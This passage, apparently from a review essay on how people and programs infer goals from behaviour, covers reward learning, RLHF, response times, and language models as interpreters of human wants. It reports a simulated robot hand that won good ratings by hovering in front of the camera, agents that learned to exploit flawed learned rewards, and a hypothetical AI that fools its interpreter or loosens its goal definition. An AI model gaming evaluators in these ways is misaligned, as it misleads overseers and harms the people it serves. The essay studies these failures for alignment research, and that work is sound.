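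The differences don't divide people neatly by country either. *Developing a Cultural Theory of Mind* describes variation within the United States in how people explain behaviour. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* adapts the fish experiment, and its title suggests that the contrast with the West may be weakening among the young.

This research doesn't directly test whether people from different cultures would interpret "It was good" or "I want you to be well" differently. Yoon and colleagues expect cultures to differ in how much speakers value being informative, being kind and appearing to be either, but all their participants were in the United States.

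### Agreement and accuracy

When people agree about what a speaker wants, they may share an assumption that is wrong. The politeness and price experiments can't test for this, because Bob is fictional and has no real opinion of the cake. A model succeeds in them if it predicts what people would say about him. The mushroom and maze experiments have right answers only because the researchers assigned the values and goals. The researchers also limited the possible answers. In the maze experiment, observers chose among four gems and didn't have to consider whether the person simply enjoyed asking for keys.

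The same method could give Ada's case a right answer. Suppose an experimenter gives 50 actors a card that says "benevolent" and another 50 a card that says "whimsical", and every actor then visits the neighbour as Ada does. Observers would probably all say "benevolent" every time, so they would agree completely but be right only half the time, because the cards make whimsy far more common than they expect.

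Outside the laboratory, the same observers would nearly always be right if whimsical Adas are as rare as most people assume. To test that assumption on real visitors, a researcher would need a way to identify each visitor's goal without already assuming this.

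## Experiments with programs that learn goals from people

Researchers have to guess what interpretive rules human listeners use, but a goal-learning program uses a rule that somebody wrote down. Researchers can therefore give two programs the same data and different rules to see whether they infer the same goal, and often the programs don't. Researchers can also check which answer is right when they choose the goal beforehand, as in the mushroom and maze experiments.

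### Means and ends

If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, her assistant could infer that she prefers the taste or that she cares about her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning from choices fails in the second case.

A program that uses this method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asks which they prefer. It then looks for the reward function that makes their answers most likely, assuming that they compare the rewards inside each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends. They prove that if each clip shows a single step and the program gets enough comparisons, the reward it learns for a situation equals the situation's whole future value, plus or minus a constant. The reward it learns for the vegetables would therefore include the value of Alice's future health.

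The small artificial world described earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose its terminal goal is worth 20 and, at each step, the agent has a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the common state.

| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy is to keep making the trip to the goal. This earns about 1.1 a step on average, since the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. By the learned rewards, the trip averages about 2.1 a step, but standing still in the intermediate state earns 16.8. A program that maximises the learned rewards therefore stands still there and actually loses 1 at every step. With the same delay, this happens whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08.

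Something similar seems to have happened in a real experiment in 2018, when researchers trained a program to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward was high while the program climbed, and the program then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They worry that an AI therapist could get stuck in the same way. Therapists treating compulsive handwashing ask patients to hold off for a minute at first, then for longer. A program that learned to value the one-minute successes for their own sake might never move on to longer waits, because a cured patient would leave and the successes would end.

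### What a preference between two clips is about

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned the assumption that people choose between clips by comparing the rewards inside each one. They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

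Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. If acts have predictable results, a clip's regret is

regret = value of the starting situation − (rewards in the clip + value of the final situation)

Here the value of a situation is the total reward that the best decisions would collect from that point on. Regret is 0 if every decision in the clip was the best available. The chance that someone prefers clip A to clip B is 1/(1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B)).

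Suppose a traveller is five steps from home and every step has a reward of −1. In clip A she takes two steps towards home, and in clip B she takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a program that assumes people add up rewards predicts they will choose each clip half the time. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so a program that assumes people judge decisions predicts they will choose A about 98% of the time.

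The two rules also differ in what the program could learn from unlimited answers. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Gambling is right if the prize is 11 and wrong if it is 9. People who add up rewards and make no mistakes will rank a clip of a win first, a safe clip second and a clip of a loss last with either prize, so the program can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. People who judge decisions will prefer a clip of a gamble to the safe clip if the prize is 11, even when the gamble lost, but not if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this second kind always identify a reward function whose best policies are the right ones.

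That is an advantage only if people do judge decisions. To find out, the researchers recruited people online to compare clips from a delivery game. A delivery earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each ordinary step lost a point or two depending on the road surface. Coins added points and roadblocks subtracted them. The regret rule predicted people's preferences better than the usual rule did. The reward functions it produced also led to better play, as scored by the game's real rewards. So the program learned a better goal from the same answers when it interpreted them differently.

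The result may not hold everywhere. People can judge decisions only if they recognise good ones, which is harder in fields they know little about. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can give either kind of preference, depending on their training and on how the question is put. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up that possibility. The idea is to bring people's answers closer to the program's rule, instead of changing the rule to fit the people. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training programs on human judgements, and developers use it to fine-tune language models.)

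An earlier follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), asked what a program learns if people judge decisions but the program assumes they are adding up rewards. It learns how far each act falls short of the best one available. For a benevolent Ada, bringing soup would score 0, staying at home would score −0.33, and an evening when the neighbour is well would score 0, since she has nothing to decide. These scores lead to the right conduct on Ada's street, but they give a helper no reason to offer the vaccine, because a healthy neighbour scores no higher than a sick one who gets soup. Marklund and colleagues add that programs that learned such scores only approximately did badly in several tasks, even when the environment stayed the same.

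### Doing and teaching

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a woman cross the garden on the pavement. How strongly it should conclude that grass is forbidden depends on whether she is teaching it. If she is just crossing, she would be equally likely to use the pavement or the grass if both were allowed, so a robot that starts with even odds should put the probability that grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot should be certain that it is forbidden.

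Either rule can be wrong, but Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot want the same result, it is safer for the robot to mistake a teacher for someone going about her business than the other way round. The proof starts with a person who isn't teaching and a robot that interprets her correctly. If she adapts her behaviour to teach that robot, the result improves or stays the same. If instead the robot starts to interpret her as a teacher when she isn't one, the result gets worse or stays the same, because the robot was already using the best rule for her.

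They tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each tile colour (orange, purple or cyan) could either be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others learned that another person would watch their route and then play a separate grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's points. The second group tended to visit several safe colours, and sometimes looped over them more than once.

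The program that assumed people were teaching did worse with both groups. For the people who were teaching, the difference was not statistically significant, but researchers would have expected this program to do clearly better, because it was based on a leading model of how people teach, which the experimenters had fitted to these participants.

Not everyone in the teaching group taught, which explains part of the result. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of that group better than the ordinary model did, while the ordinary model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group with that mixture, the teaching program's accuracy fell to 90%, while the other program's hardly changed. This fall was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody had identified.

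Milli and Dragan also show that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. Suppose a record contains nine acts by people with two different goals. Only a person with the relevant goal would do six of the acts, so any sensible model identifies the goal behind them. The other three are ambiguous, and two of these come from people with the second goal. One model gets the overall frequency of each act right but gives the two goals even odds for each ambiguous act. Another makes the whole record a quarter as probable but gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the second goal for each ambiguous act. The second model predicts the acts less well, but it assigns a higher probability to the true goals behind all nine, 0.148 against 0.125. A researcher who chooses a planner by testing its predictions may therefore choose the wrong one for inferring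 goals.

### People who misunderstand the controls

Some actions that look like mistakes are sensible given the person's false beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a program that first uses tasks with known goals to learn what someone believes about how a system works. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person is trying to do in other tasks.

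The known tasks have to be varied. If the program observes someone pursuing only one goal, it can explain all her actions by inferring that she believes every action leads straight to that goal. If she presses the wrong button, for example, it can infer that she thinks all the buttons lead there. This explanation stops working when she pursues several different goals.

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which could be in any of nine places. People crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. From their unassisted play, the program estimated game physics under which their moves would have been more sensible, and these ran slower than the real game. It then helped each player by working out where they expected a button press to take the craft and choosing the press that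 would actually take it there.

With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Reddy and colleagues couldn't check the estimated beliefs directly, because nobody knows exactly what physics a player has in mind, but the estimates were accurate enough to be useful.

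Reddy and colleagues tested whether programs could infer reward functions only on simulated people in a grid. A standard program assumed that the simulated person understood the grid, and it learned the wrong rewards. A second program used estimates of the person's beliefs and learned accurate rewards. A third tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, without any known goals. It did better than chance but much worse than the program that had learned the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about separating a person's planner from her goals.

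### Learning people's errors or assuming them

False beliefs are only one kind of error. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a more general approach, in which a program learns a person's whole planner from data and nobody has to specify her biases. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But to make the planner learnable, they had to replace exact planning with an approximation, which reduced accuracy by much more than the learning improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

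Two years later, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a program could gain from that knowledge. They simulated people with various biases by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. The researchers placed them in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the program either the correct model of how the person plans or the usual assumption of noisy rationality.

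The usual assumption sometimes made the program's estimates worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one example, a simulated person walks to a small, nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A program built on the assumption that she sees both infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

But a program with the right planner could often learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Every bias except a form of loss aversion had this effect at some strength. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a driver trying to merge into traffic. The program considered four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed.

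| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability the program gives the true goal |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

The program started at 25% and learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged in much the same way whatever the goal. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake only if they cared enough about speed.

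All of this depends on knowing the bias, as the example of Ada shows. In the earlier calculation, a patient Ada brought soup on about 66% of ill evenings whatever her goal, while an impatient Ada would do so on about 60% if benevolent and 69% if whimsical. An interpreter who wrongly thinks a patient Ada is impatient will take her actual rate as evidence of whimsy, because it is closer to 69% than to 60%. After about 650 ill evenings, the odds will typically have moved towards whimsy by a factor of 100, even if she is benevolent. The interpreter would probably not notice the mistake, because 66% is so close to the 69% expected of a whimsical Ada.

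Chan and colleagues found that programs given the kind of bias a person had, but not its strength, still tended to do better than programs that assumed noisy rationality. But all the people in this study were simulated, because researchers can't check what real people want without first assuming something about the biases they are trying to study.

### What the evaluator thinks she saw

Programs that learn from human ratings have a related problem, since people may misunderstand what they are rating. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera instead, and people who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a program should treat a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened.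 The good ratings would then count in favour of grasping, not hovering.

In their model, an evaluator cares about a list of features. Her score for a piece of behaviour is

score = sum over features of (how much of the feature she believes is present × how much she values it)

Suppose someone is rating computer code, and she cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. From her scores for three pieces of code, a program can work out how she values the last three features, including that validity adds 2 to a score. A fourth piece is valid but has a security flaw. She doesn't notice the flaw, so she gives the piece 2.

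| What the program assumes or learns | How it infers she values a security flaw |
|---|---|
| She noticed the flaw in the fourth piece | 0, so flaws are harmless |
| She missed the flaw in the fourth piece | Anything, even a large positive number |
| She missed that flaw, but noticed one in a fifth, valid piece and gave it −3 | −5 |

In the second row, the program has the right rule but not enough evidence. None of her scores depends on what she thinks of flaws, so a reward function that gives points for flaws fits those scores perfectly. In the third row, her score for the fifth piece supplies the missing evidence, because −3 is 2 for validity minus 5 for the flaw. The program gets the right answer even though she is still wrong about the fourth piece.

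Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this works. They represent each piece of behaviour as a list of numbers, one for each feature. The ambiguity vanishes if the true list for every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the lists that the evaluator believed she saw. She may be wrong about many individual cases, as long as her beliefs vary enough to cover every feature that matters. Prior knowledge of her values can make up for missing evidence. For instance, if the program knows that two features have equal and opposite values for her, it needs one fewer score.

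The proof assumes that the program knows exactly which features the evaluator cares about and what she believes about each case. Lang and Forré point out that this could assume away the problem. A model with the single feature "goodness" would fit any evaluator, but to know how much goodness each behaviour contained, the program would already need to know what she wanted. So the features have to be easier to identify than her goals. They also show that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose, but do not test, building one from large general-purpose AI models.

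### Acting on every goal that fits

When several reward functions still fit the data, most programs pick one and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them. Their program works out how much each possible decision would lose under each reward function and chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss.

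In one example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The program has to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left along a road of these objects. The correct answer is 0.39. The program learns about her from one demonstration and five comparisons. The reward functions consistent with them give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so it isn't certain which way she prefers to steer. The program answers 0.2, the midpoint, which is off by 0.19, and reports that it could be wrong by up to 0.82. If it had picked one of the consistent reward functions at random, it could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

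By the same method, a helper deciding whether to offer Ada's neighbour the vaccine should toss a coin. Ada loses 0.18 a day if she is benevolent and the helper withholds the vaccine, or if she is whimsical and the helper offers it. Tossing a coin keeps her expected loss to no more than 0.09 a day.

Like the earlier bound on a helper's regret, this ignores how likely each goal is. If the helper is 99% sure that Ada is benevolent, always offering the vaccine has an expected loss of 0.0018 a day, about a fiftieth of the coin's. Lazzati and Metelli say their method is for cases where the program has no such probabilities. The method is probably more useful as a warning. If the worst-case loss is large, the program should look for more evidence before it does anything that can't be undone.

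The method also needs an interpretive rule, because somebody has to decide which goals fit. When the evidence is a demonstration, Lazzati and Metelli let the researcher set how far the person may fall short of the best possible result. If the researcher assumes Ada never falls short, her soup rules out malice. But a malicious Ada who wanted her neighbour ill would lose only about 0.10 a day by bringing soup, since he would be ill on 18% of evenings instead of 29%. A researcher who allows errors of that size cannot rule out malice.

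### Where one rule is good enough

Goal learning can still work well in a narrow field. The Google Maps system mentioned earlier assumes that drivers mostly choose routes that are good by their own standards. Rawat and Rust report that its reward function has 360 million adjustable numbers, and they know of no larger published application of the method.

Even there, the researchers had to choose a planner. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a trade-off between planners that always take the best route and planners that allow for some randomness in people's choices but need more computation. The researchers' method lets them set how far ahead the second kind plans, and they could judge that choice by the quality of the resulting routes.

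That is a reasonable test for a system that only recommends routes, because its mistakes about a driver's motives do little harm. Suppose a driver takes a longer road every morning because it passes her daughter's school, and the system assumes that she likes the road. Its recommendation will be wrong only when her daughter changes schools. The driver can then ignore it, and the system can learn from her new trips. She loses a few minutes at most. A helper who gives the neighbour a vaccine can't learn from a mistake this way, because there will be no more ill evenings on which to see what Ada does.

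## Evidence about the process behind a choice

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers a person's policy, meaning everything she would do or say, but not the thinking behind it. Two people can carry the same soup to the same door while thinking different things. An interpreter who could observe some of that thinking might be able to tell apart goals that fit the same policy.

### Programs that make the same decision

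In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong argues that two programs can have identical outputs while using different internal models, and that we can then feel confident they want different things. His example is a program that plays for Alice in the poker hand where she calls Bob's raise. The program can estimate her chance of winning either from her cards or from how confident Bob looks, and it compares the estimate with 0.5.

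| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on | Alice's cards | Bob's manner |
| Estimated chance that Alice wins | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Calls if the estimate is | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Decision | Call | Call |

Program A seems to want the money and expect to win, while Program B seems to want Bob to win and expect him to. The difference in goals lies in the direction of the comparison.

A and B would play differently in other hands, so watching more poker could tell them apart. It couldn't distinguish A from a Program C that subtracts A's estimate from 1 and calls if the result is below 0.5, because the two play identically in every possible hand. C wants to win if its number is a correct estimate of Alice's chance of losing, but if the number is a badly mistaken estimate of her chance of winning, C wants to lose and always makes the wrong choice.

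Armstrong chooses between such readings by looking at how a number behaves in the rest of the program. If C's number for similar hands rises whenever Alice loses, it is acting as an estimate of whether she will lose. By that standard, a variable is a belief about something if it tracks that thing and is corrected when the truth is revealed. A goal is whatever determines whether a belief makes a given choice more or less likely.

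A program can also learn badly, which makes this standard harder to apply. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives a clue and Alice guesses which word on the table he means. He says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", and she picks "New York" because it is on the coast. If her model of Bob's associations gets worse with every round, she may be trying to lose, or she may be very bad at understanding him. Armstrong would say she is trying to win and failing if that model is part of a larger one she uses whenever she thinks about Bob.

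### Quick choices and strong preferences

If Alice is human, we can't read her program, but we can time her decisions. People usually decide faster when one option is much better for them than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to recover preferences from noisy choices.

Without evidence about the process behind a choice, an interpreter who knows which option someone chooses more often still can't tell which she prefers on average, unless he assumes something about the noise in her choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20, whose taste for risk varies from day to day. On 60% of days she takes the safe dollar, but she prefers it only slightly. On some of the other days she likes the gamble very much, so on average the gamble is worth more to her. An interpreter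 who assumed that her taste for risk varied symmetrically would wrongly conclude that she prefers the safe dollar on average.

Suppose someone chooses option x with probability p and option y otherwise. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. Her choices reveal that x is at least as good for her on average if

(1 − p) × F_y(t) ≤ p × F_x(t) for every t

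Whatever time limit we set, Ada must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. Here are two possible records of 100 evenings on which she either took soup to her neighbour or telephoned him.

| Decided within | Soup | Telephone, first record | Telephone, second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 35 | 15 | 32 |
| 8 seconds | 50 | 30 | 37 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 40 |

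In the first record, she chooses soup more often than the telephone within every time limit. If we pair her quickest telephone choice with her quickest soup choice, her second quickest with her second quickest, and so on, the soup choice in each pair is at least as fast. Each preference for the telephone therefore has a matching preference for soup that is at least as strong, so soup is better on average. In the second record, she telephones more often than she takes soup when she decides within 2 seconds. Those quick calls might reflect such strong preferences that telephoning is better on average, so the rule doesn't determine which is better. The rule doesn't determine this for the gambler either, since about half of her gambles would be quicker than any of her safe choices.

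The interpreter needs to know only that stronger preferences lead to quicker choices and that the relation between strength and speed, whatever its exact form, is the same for both options. The second assumption fails if Ada has to look up the telephone number before she decides, because her telephone choices will then be slow for a reason unrelated to what she wants.

### How much timing helps

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the method and reviews a test of it on 31 people choosing between snacks. Slightly more than 60% of the choices met the condition. The researchers also predicted choices between pairs of snacks, using only data from each person's choices between a reference snack and each of 17 others. If someone usually picks crisps over the reference snack, and usually picks nuts over it too, we can't tell from that alone which she prefers. But if she picks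 crisps faster, allowing for how often she picks each, she probably likes crisps more.

About 80% of these predictions were correct, compared with 74% for a standard model that used choices without times. Some of the correct predictions didn't need timing, because the person had chosen one snack over the reference and the reference over the other. Where only timing could rank the two snacks, about 65% of predictions were correct, and accuracy approached 100% for the pairs with the largest differences in timing. The overall gain is modest, but the size of the timing difference gives some indication of when to trust a prediction.

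Benkert and colleagues also use timing to separate a preference from a bias, which is closer to the problem of fallible people. In their experiment, about 600 people each saw one of three forms. The share who chose to stay unvaccinated was 30.3% when a vaccination appointment was the default, 34.2% when no appointment was the default, and 33.5% on a neutral form. Using the choices and response times from the two forms with defaults, the researchers predicted 33.8% for the neutral form, whereas averaging the two results gives 32.3%. When they repeatedly resampled the data, the timing method came closer to the neutral result than two alternatives did in 55% of samples.

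The method assumes that either default sways an indifferent person equally, and that the person goes along with either equally fast. The test also treats answers on the neutral form as what people really want. That is a reasonable assumption, but it is a normative one that response times cannot establish.

Timing is most useful when a preference is so strong that someone almost always makes the same choice. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, model a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a boundary. In their simplest version, if one option is better by r, then

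chance of choosing it = 1/(1 + exp(−2r))

average time = tanh(r)/r

With r = 3, a person chooses the better option 99.75% of the time, and with r = 4, 99.97%, so it would take thousands of choices to distinguish the two. But the average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.25 in the model's units, which is much easier to notice. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when decision times are also used. Their method also outperformed choice-only learning in experiments on preferences between images.

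*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same model of decisions to a program that has to adapt to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. It shows that choices alone can't guarantee correct adaptation to every new person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

None of this helps with the original question about Ada. Once a well day is scored at 2.03, the benevolent and whimsical Adas gain equally from bringing soup, so if speed depends on the gain, they decide equally fast. A quick decision is evidence against the Ada who wants nothing, because she should be as slow as anyone choosing between equally good options. The Ada who always does what she hates is harder to rule out, since she could decide as quickly as a competent Ada.

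### What a quick choice means

Interpreting how long someone took to choose also requires a rule. Some psychologists have taken quick choices to be instinctive and slow ones to be deliberate. By that rule, if people are quicker to share money than to keep it, they are generous by instinct. But if quick choices reflect strong preferences, the same times show only that these people were more inclined to share.

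*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* compares the two rules. When the researchers controlled for strength of preference, selfish and generous choices took equally long. In an earlier data set, people contributed slightly more than half their money to a group, and contributing was the quicker choice. In one of the new experiments, people contributed slightly less than half, and contributing was slower. Differences in strength of preference would produce this reversal, but a fixed instinct to share would not.

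Researchers can at least partly test rules that link process to value. *Response time and utility* (2017) gives conditions that people's choices and response times must meet if decision time really depends on the difference in value. A single pair of options is not enough for such a test because, as Benkert and colleagues note, some distribution of noise will fit any choices and times for that pair if nothing restricts the noise.

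Tasks with a known right answer support the rule better. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Applying the rule to soup assumes that comparing wants is like comparing numbers. People seem to make this assumption themselves. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers can learn about someone's attitude to others from how quickly that person decides, even without seeing the choices.

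Gaze would need a similar rule. Ada might look longer at the soup pot because she wants to take soup, or because she can't remember whether she added salt.

### The problem moves inward

Even if a scanner could record everything that happened in Ada's brain, the interpreter would still have to decide which activity was a want, which was a belief and which was a mistake. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong compares this to having a program's full code with no labels on its parts. One person might label one part "beliefs" and another "preferences", and someone else might swap the labels. A third person could treat both parts as wires that pass information along and call everything else the "action selector", which again gives the interpretation in which Ada wants nothing.

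Stricter definitions rule out many of these labellings. For example, a definition could require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs when new evidence arrives. Armstrong would add facts about people, such as that red faces and shouting indicate anger. But somebody has to supply these assumptions, because the code doesn't contain them.

One commenter asked what would happen if no part of the program was a preference, and a preference was instead something onlookers calculate from many parts at once, with a formula that exists only in their heads. Armstrong agreed that preferences are an interpretation of a system, though he thought they might be a natural one. Another commenter offered a reason to think so. When two hockey teams change ends, each keeps its skills and tactics but shoots at the other net, which is much easier to describe if the target is separate from everything else.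 Armstrong replied that only experiment could show whether the separation would also be simple for a machine without a human theory of mind.

### Can human assumptions be extracted more easily than goals?

Armstrong, in a related post about a "non-human" Alice, also called *Figuring out what Alice wants*, proposed extracting the assumptions that people already make about one another and giving them to a machine. He called learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

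A commenter asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong answered that the assumptions behind those inferences would be more useful, because a machine that had them could learn anyone's values. The commenter accepted that this might save work but didn't see how it made the problem easier. Someone's method of judging others also has to be inferred from what they do and say, so the theorem applies to it too. Armstrong eventually conceded that extracting the assumptions "is no easier", though he thought both tasks were possible.

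Armstrong's reason was that he wanted to look inside people's minds. He defined a *proto-preference* as a mental model of a real or imagined situation, with a label marking something in it as better or worse. If Ada pictures her neighbour alone with no supper and feels that this is bad, that is a proto-preference. Two people with the same policy can have different proto-preferences, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding them. Armstrong acknowledged that he still had to assume these labels correspond to what a person really wants.

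The commenter then asked how anyone would know which models and labels were a person's own. When Ada imagines how disappointed her neighbour would be, her brain contains a model of him, with labels for what is bad for him. An interpreter who mistook those labels for hers would conclude that anyone with a good imagination was benevolent, even a malicious Ada who enjoys the thought of his disappointment. The commenter also expected neuroscientists to say that their models and data weren't good enough for the task and wouldn't be within ten years. Armstrong admitted that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience. Even so, the commenter said they were more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

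The commenter seems right that the proposal still needs assumptions. Its advantage is that one set of assumptions would serve for many people, and researchers could check that set against cases where nearly everyone agrees.

### An alien who trusts the wrong statements

Armstrong later described an alien interpreter who starts with different assumptions and may never correct them. While studying humans, she notices that what they say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and on whether they are excited or calm. Members of her own species mean what they say in public under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans do too. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and they generally act in line with the praise.

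If we take her aside to explain her mistake, she disregards what we say because we are speaking calmly and in private. She may even politely agree, since she thinks such agreement commits her to nothing. If we make a passionate public speech instead, other people contradict us, and she notices that we planned the speech in private. She correctly concludes that passionate speeches of this kind are insincere, and her theory becomes harder to correct.

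We would have the same trouble understanding the alien. Armstrong points out that a benevolent alien who believed our public statements might look exactly like a whimsical one who believed our private statements. A brain scanner wouldn't necessarily help her, because she would find different activity in calm and excited speakers but could label the excited state as the sincere one.

A commenter suggested that the alien look for facts that people have a reason to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. Armstrong replied that human psychologists can design such tests because they already share the theory of mind of the people they study. That objection seems too strong, because the alien could check a claim about how much money someone has without understanding people very well. But she would have to assume that people are honest about their wants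 in the same settings where they are honest about their money. Armstrong wasn't sure that the problem was unsolvable. He presented the story as a warning that interpreters may need stronger assumptions than they expect.

### Disappointment as evidence

Human interpreters start from a better position, and a modest rule can help them a lot. Armstrong suggests using regret and surprise, which show where events differed from what someone hoped or expected. For example, soup fails to cure Ada's neighbour one time in ten. When it fails, a benevolent Ada is sorry, while a whimsical Ada is pleased because she can visit again tomorrow.

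Suppose a sensor can tell whether she is sorry or pleased and is right 80% of the time. Each "sorry" reading then multiplies the odds that she is benevolent by 4, and each "pleased" reading divides them by 4. Five failures would take about 50 visits. If she is benevolent, they would typically produce four "sorry" readings and one "pleased" reading, which multiplies the odds by 64.

Someone has to establish which sensor reading means "sorry", and researchers could do this by recording people who have just lost a wallet or missed a train. This assumes that such people are usually sorry about it, and that the same signal means the same thing when Ada's neighbour stays ill. If so, a "sorry" reading from Ada is evidence that she is neither whimsical nor malicious and terrible at planning. It isn't evidence against her caring only about her reputation as a cook, because she would be just as sorry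 when the soup failed.

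## Language models as interpreters of what people want

To use Ada's disappointment as evidence, an interpreter has to know how disappointed people look and what usually disappoints them. No programmer could list everything people know about one another in this way, but novels, advice columns and online arguments are full of it. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of such text. The models learn to predict how a text continues, and predicting the rest of a story about an offended guest is easier with some idea of what offended guests want. The trained model therefore contains an interpretive rule that nobody deliberately wrote.

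Armstrong thinks this rule can supply the normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, he describes a small test on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In his prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and mentioned the money and prestige. Armstrong then changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, whom Kasparov was trying to encourage. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

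The bad move was the same in both questions, so the model must have used the context. But the questions were easy, and the second nearly stated Kasparov's aim. A commenter repeated the test on a version of the model that OpenAI hadn't trained on human feedback, and got inventive but useless answers. So GPT-3's sensible answers depended partly on human feedback, and OpenAI decided who gave it and what to ask of them.

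Armstrong added two cautions. A model could write sensibly about human flourishing while a machine that relied on it used a different concept of "human" or "flourishing". The machine would also have to extend these concepts to new situations as we would, and nobody has defined them for every situation. One commenter expected neither problem to be serious, because text reflects the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles", for example, because dogs are mammals. Another replied that a machine with the goal of ensuring human flourishing has an incentive to loosen the definition of "flourishing", since a looser one is easier to satisfy. Developers could keep the interpreter separate from the system that acts, but the acting system might then learn to fool the interpreter.

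Armstrong would ask the model directly what a person wants. A commenter suggested using it as a planner instead, to predict what someone with each possible goal would do, and then inferring the person's goal from what they did. The commenter thought that text describes people's behaviour better than their reasons for it. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) takes the second approach with a robot that helps someone build a structure. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts plausible actions. The robot then gives more weight to the designs whose predicted actions match what the person has done.

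### Do models understand how people choose?

Either method depends on how well the model understands human choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* by asking several models to predict nearly 10,000 known human choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10.

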